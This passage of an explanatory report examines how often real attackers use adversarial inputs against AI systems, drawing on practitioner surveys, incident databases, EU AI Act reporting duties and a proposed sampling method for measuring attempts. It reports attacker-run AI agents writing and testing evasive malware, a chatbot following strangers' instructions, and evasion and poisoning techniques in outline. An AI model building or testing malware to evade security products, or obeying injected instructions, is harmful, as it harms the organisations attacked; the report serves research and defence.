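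- Six described data breaches.
- Four described other ordinary attacks, such as the theft of computing power.
- Two described poisoning of training data.
- Three described evasion.

Two of the three evasion reports concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third concerned job seekers who submitted many entries to find out what worked. That leaves one fairly clear case of deliberate evasion among 139 people. In answer to a later question, another respondent described users who tried different comments to learn what set off spam and abuse filters, then shared what they learned.

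Even in a random sample, one case in 139 would be compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 4%. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities. Respondents could report only the attacks they had noticed.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a second survey, which asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 what outsiders could access in their systems. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders both the model's parameters and a way to submit inputs, which a white-box attack requires. Counting every system that let outsiders submit inputs, with or without access to the parameters, raises the figure to 34.6%. A quarter described systems that gave outsiders no access to the data, the model or its outputs.

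Query limits further reduce attackers' opportunities. About 37% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries and about 16% allowed fewer than 100, while another 16% set no limit. Of the 11 published black-box attacks that the researchers compared with these answers, only two needed fewer than 100 queries.

These figures weaken the simplest argument that risk grows with deployment, which is that every new system is a new target. But they cover only the access that practitioners knew about. A respondent whose product contains a public vision encoder might say that outsiders cannot see the model, even though an attacker could download the encoder, its most vulnerable part. Most respondents also worked for companies based in Europe or North America, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

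### What the incident databases contain

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures, mostly from the news and research papers. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched one of the largest collections, the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

A keyword search misses reports that describe an attack in other words. Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, searched six databases in November 2023 using a longer list of terms, and then read the candidates. Four of the databases covered AI and two covered computer security in general. An entry qualified fully only if it met four conditions:

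1. It reliably described a real event.
2. Somebody had deliberately exploited a weakness.
3. The weakness was in an AI component.
4. The attack had caused demonstrable harm.

Six entries met all four conditions. Another 27 met three conditions fully and the fourth partly, and most of those were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. Eight more might have qualified but lacked enough detail to tell. None of these entries came from the two general security databases.

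Only three of the six cases concern inputs that got past a classifier. People made small changes to posts so that false claims about COVID-19 would escape Facebook's filters, and a coordinated group uploaded many versions of a suicide video to TikTok. The third is the Chinese tax fraud described earlier, in which criminals used animated photographs to pass a face check. The other three involve a chatbot that learned abusive language from its users, a Twitter bot that followed strangers' instructions, and malicious code in software used by PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

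In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) collected 32 AI security incidents from earlier and new reports. They concluded that many of the incidents happened because organisations had not followed good security and privacy practice. The total covers AI security in general, so it does not show how many incidents involved adversarial inputs. In *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents*, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) list anonymous reports as the collection's source. Anonymity encourages companies to report incidents but makes their accounts hard to check.

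Bieringer's group compared nine databases in June 2024 and wrote that AI security incidents "seem not to occur widely". In 2020 the research firm Gartner had predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. The databases contain no evidence of a share anywhere near that. Tuovinen and Halunen judged that attacks on AI weaknesses did not yet account for an appreciable share of the cost of cybercrime.

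### Cases sorted by technique

| Technique | Documented cases with real attackers |
|---|---|
| Input computed from a gradient | None confirmed in these collections |
| Trial and error against a working system or a private copy | Malware tested on security products; users testing spam filters; many versions of a banned video on TikTok |
| Plain disguise | Phishing pages with blurred logos; animated photographs at a face check; probably tyres on Russian aircraft |

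The division is approximate, because an attacker may find a good disguise by trial and error. Investigators also usually see only the finished input, which may not show how the attacker made it.

The malware case is the most recent. In May 2026 the security company Sophos found an attacker running about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), the agents wrote malware and tested it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft on separate virtual machines. They saved every result, improved on it in the next round, and eventually produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 evasion techniques. The attacker later used the output to steal data and deploy ransomware.

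This is evidence that attacks are becoming cheaper to develop. At least one criminal now appears to be using AI agents to build the kind of attack tool that Sophos's Konstantin Berlin had called the expensive part. But the case does not show that attackers have turned to adversarial machine learning, because Sophos does not say the agents were targeting the classifiers in these products. A single case also cannot establish a trend, and Sophos sells protection against such attacks.

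Computed changes might work against malware detectors too. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack in which researchers needed to change only a few bytes in a file. Criminals therefore have an effective method available but have not been seen using it.

The best-known military example is less certain than the headlines about it. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, described it at a September 2024 event, which the think tank CSIS published as *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*. She said many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above once it has tyres on its wings, and called this a "classic unclassified example". She did not mention Russia in that passage.

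The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) connected the remark to Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base. Satellite pictures had shown tyres on them in 2023, after Ukrainian drone attacks. The connection is plausible, especially as Russia had also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac. But some observers thought the tyres were there to protect the aircraft from drones. The outlet's explanation concerns missiles that compare incoming images with stored ones, which does not necessarily involve a trained classifier. Neither account gives figures on whether the tyres worked.

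Moore's main complaint was that models are slow to fix. If retraining a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings takes six months, the other side can put something else on the wings the next day. An attacker who can change a disguise that quickly has little reason to compute a subtle one.

Attackers have also shown interest in AI systems that read text. The Twitter bot in Tuovinen and Halunen's list ran on a language model, and in some other incidents on the list, people used written instructions to run code on the computer hosting the model. Someone who wants to mislead an agent may therefore find it easier to use hidden text than a perturbed picture.

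Criminals can also use computed perturbations without learning the mathematics. Tuovinen and Halunen discuss Nightshade, which adds small computed changes to artists' pictures so that image generators trained on them without permission learn the wrong things. Nightshade is a poisoning attack, not evasion, and its users may have a good reason for it. But it shows how developers could package a technical attack for people who don't understand how it works. A similar tool for getting pictures past a moderation system would reduce the effort an attacker needs much more than another research paper would.

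### Why the count is low, and why it could rise

An attack enters the record only if someone notices it, reports it and describes it clearly enough for a later search to find. Tuovinen and Halunen think that losses at each stage probably contributed to their low count, along with the actual rarity of attacks. As an invented example, suppose that companies notice half of all successful attacks, publicly report a fifth of those, and describe half of the reported ones clearly enough. The search would then find 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5% of successful attacks, so six recorded cases would imply about 120 successful attacks.

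The cases missing from the databases probably differ from the recorded ones. A company may hide an embarrassing fraud, while a demonstration on a car attracts reporters. Tuovinen and Halunen warn that self-driving cars appear often partly because researchers and the media give them so much attention. Subtle attacks are especially likely to be missing, because a person looking at the input sees nothing wrong.

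By the same arithmetic, the count could rise without any more attacks. If companies began to report 60% of the attacks they noticed instead of 20%, the number of recorded cases would triple. New databases, new laws and greater public interest could all have this effect.

Broad definitions also inflate the numbers. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* cites a study by HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, in which 77% of companies had identified AI-related breaches. The same article reports that two in five organisations had an AI privacy breach or security incident, and that only a quarter of those incidents were malicious attacks. Neither figure measures adversarial inputs. Bieringer's group proposes a definition of an AI security incident that also includes events that only potentially affect a system, so a database using that definition could grow through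 researchers' tests alone.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Reporting laws could eventually produce better records. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be robust and secure. The article names evasion and poisoning but requires measures against them only "where appropriate", as Grosse and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas sets out the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

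| High-risk systems | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that other EU laws regulate | 2 August 2028 |

Even then, Article 15 will not cover many of the systems that attackers are known to target. The Act does not list spam or phishing filters as high-risk uses, and it does not apply to military systems. Its high-risk category for biometrics also excludes systems that only confirm people are who they claim to be, such as the face check in the tax fraud.

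The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so this duty will probably have little effect before the new dates. In November 2025 the European Commission was still preparing guidance on how to report. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents under Article 55, which the postponement does not affect.

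Mandatory reporting of serious incidents will not show how often people attempt attacks, because a provider does not have to report a perturbed image that its system blocked, or one that got through and did little harm. The argument that risk grows with deployment depends on those attempts as well as on the rare disasters.

### Measuring attempts per system

Large providers of email, moderation and identity checks already have most of the data needed to measure how often attackers try crafted inputs. Each could randomly sample its inputs every three months, including ones that its classifier had confidently accepted. Trained reviewers would look for attacks and sort them by technique, using the same rules each time. The provider would publish the number of attacks found, along with the number of inputs sampled and systems in use.

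The samples would have to be large. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 10,000 contains one on average, and a rise to two could easily be chance. A sample of a million contains about 100, and a rise to 200 would be unmistakable. Companies could reduce the reviewing by having software remove inputs that are almost certainly harmless, as long as reviewers also checked some of those.

Reviewers will miss some attacks, but a company can estimate how many by secretly adding some of its own to the sample. If reviewers find 40 of 100 planted attacks and 30 real ones, the sample probably contains about 75 real attacks. This estimate assumes that the planted attacks are as hard to spot as the real ones, so the planted attacks should include subtle perturbations as well as blurred logos. Repeating this test with every review would prevent better detection from looking like an increase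 in attacks.

Gradient-built inputs are harder to identify, but it is sometimes possible. When an attacker has altered a known picture, such as a banned photograph, analysts can subtract the original and examine the difference. If that difference moves a public encoder's embedding much further than random changes of the same size do, someone probably computed it. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the attacker might have used a different encoder.

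Researchers could test the growth argument directly with several years of such figures. If attempts per system held steady as the number of systems grew, total attempts would be growing with deployment, which would support the argument. If attempts per system fell as fast as deployment grew, the total would stay the same, which would suggest a fixed pool of attackers spread over more targets.
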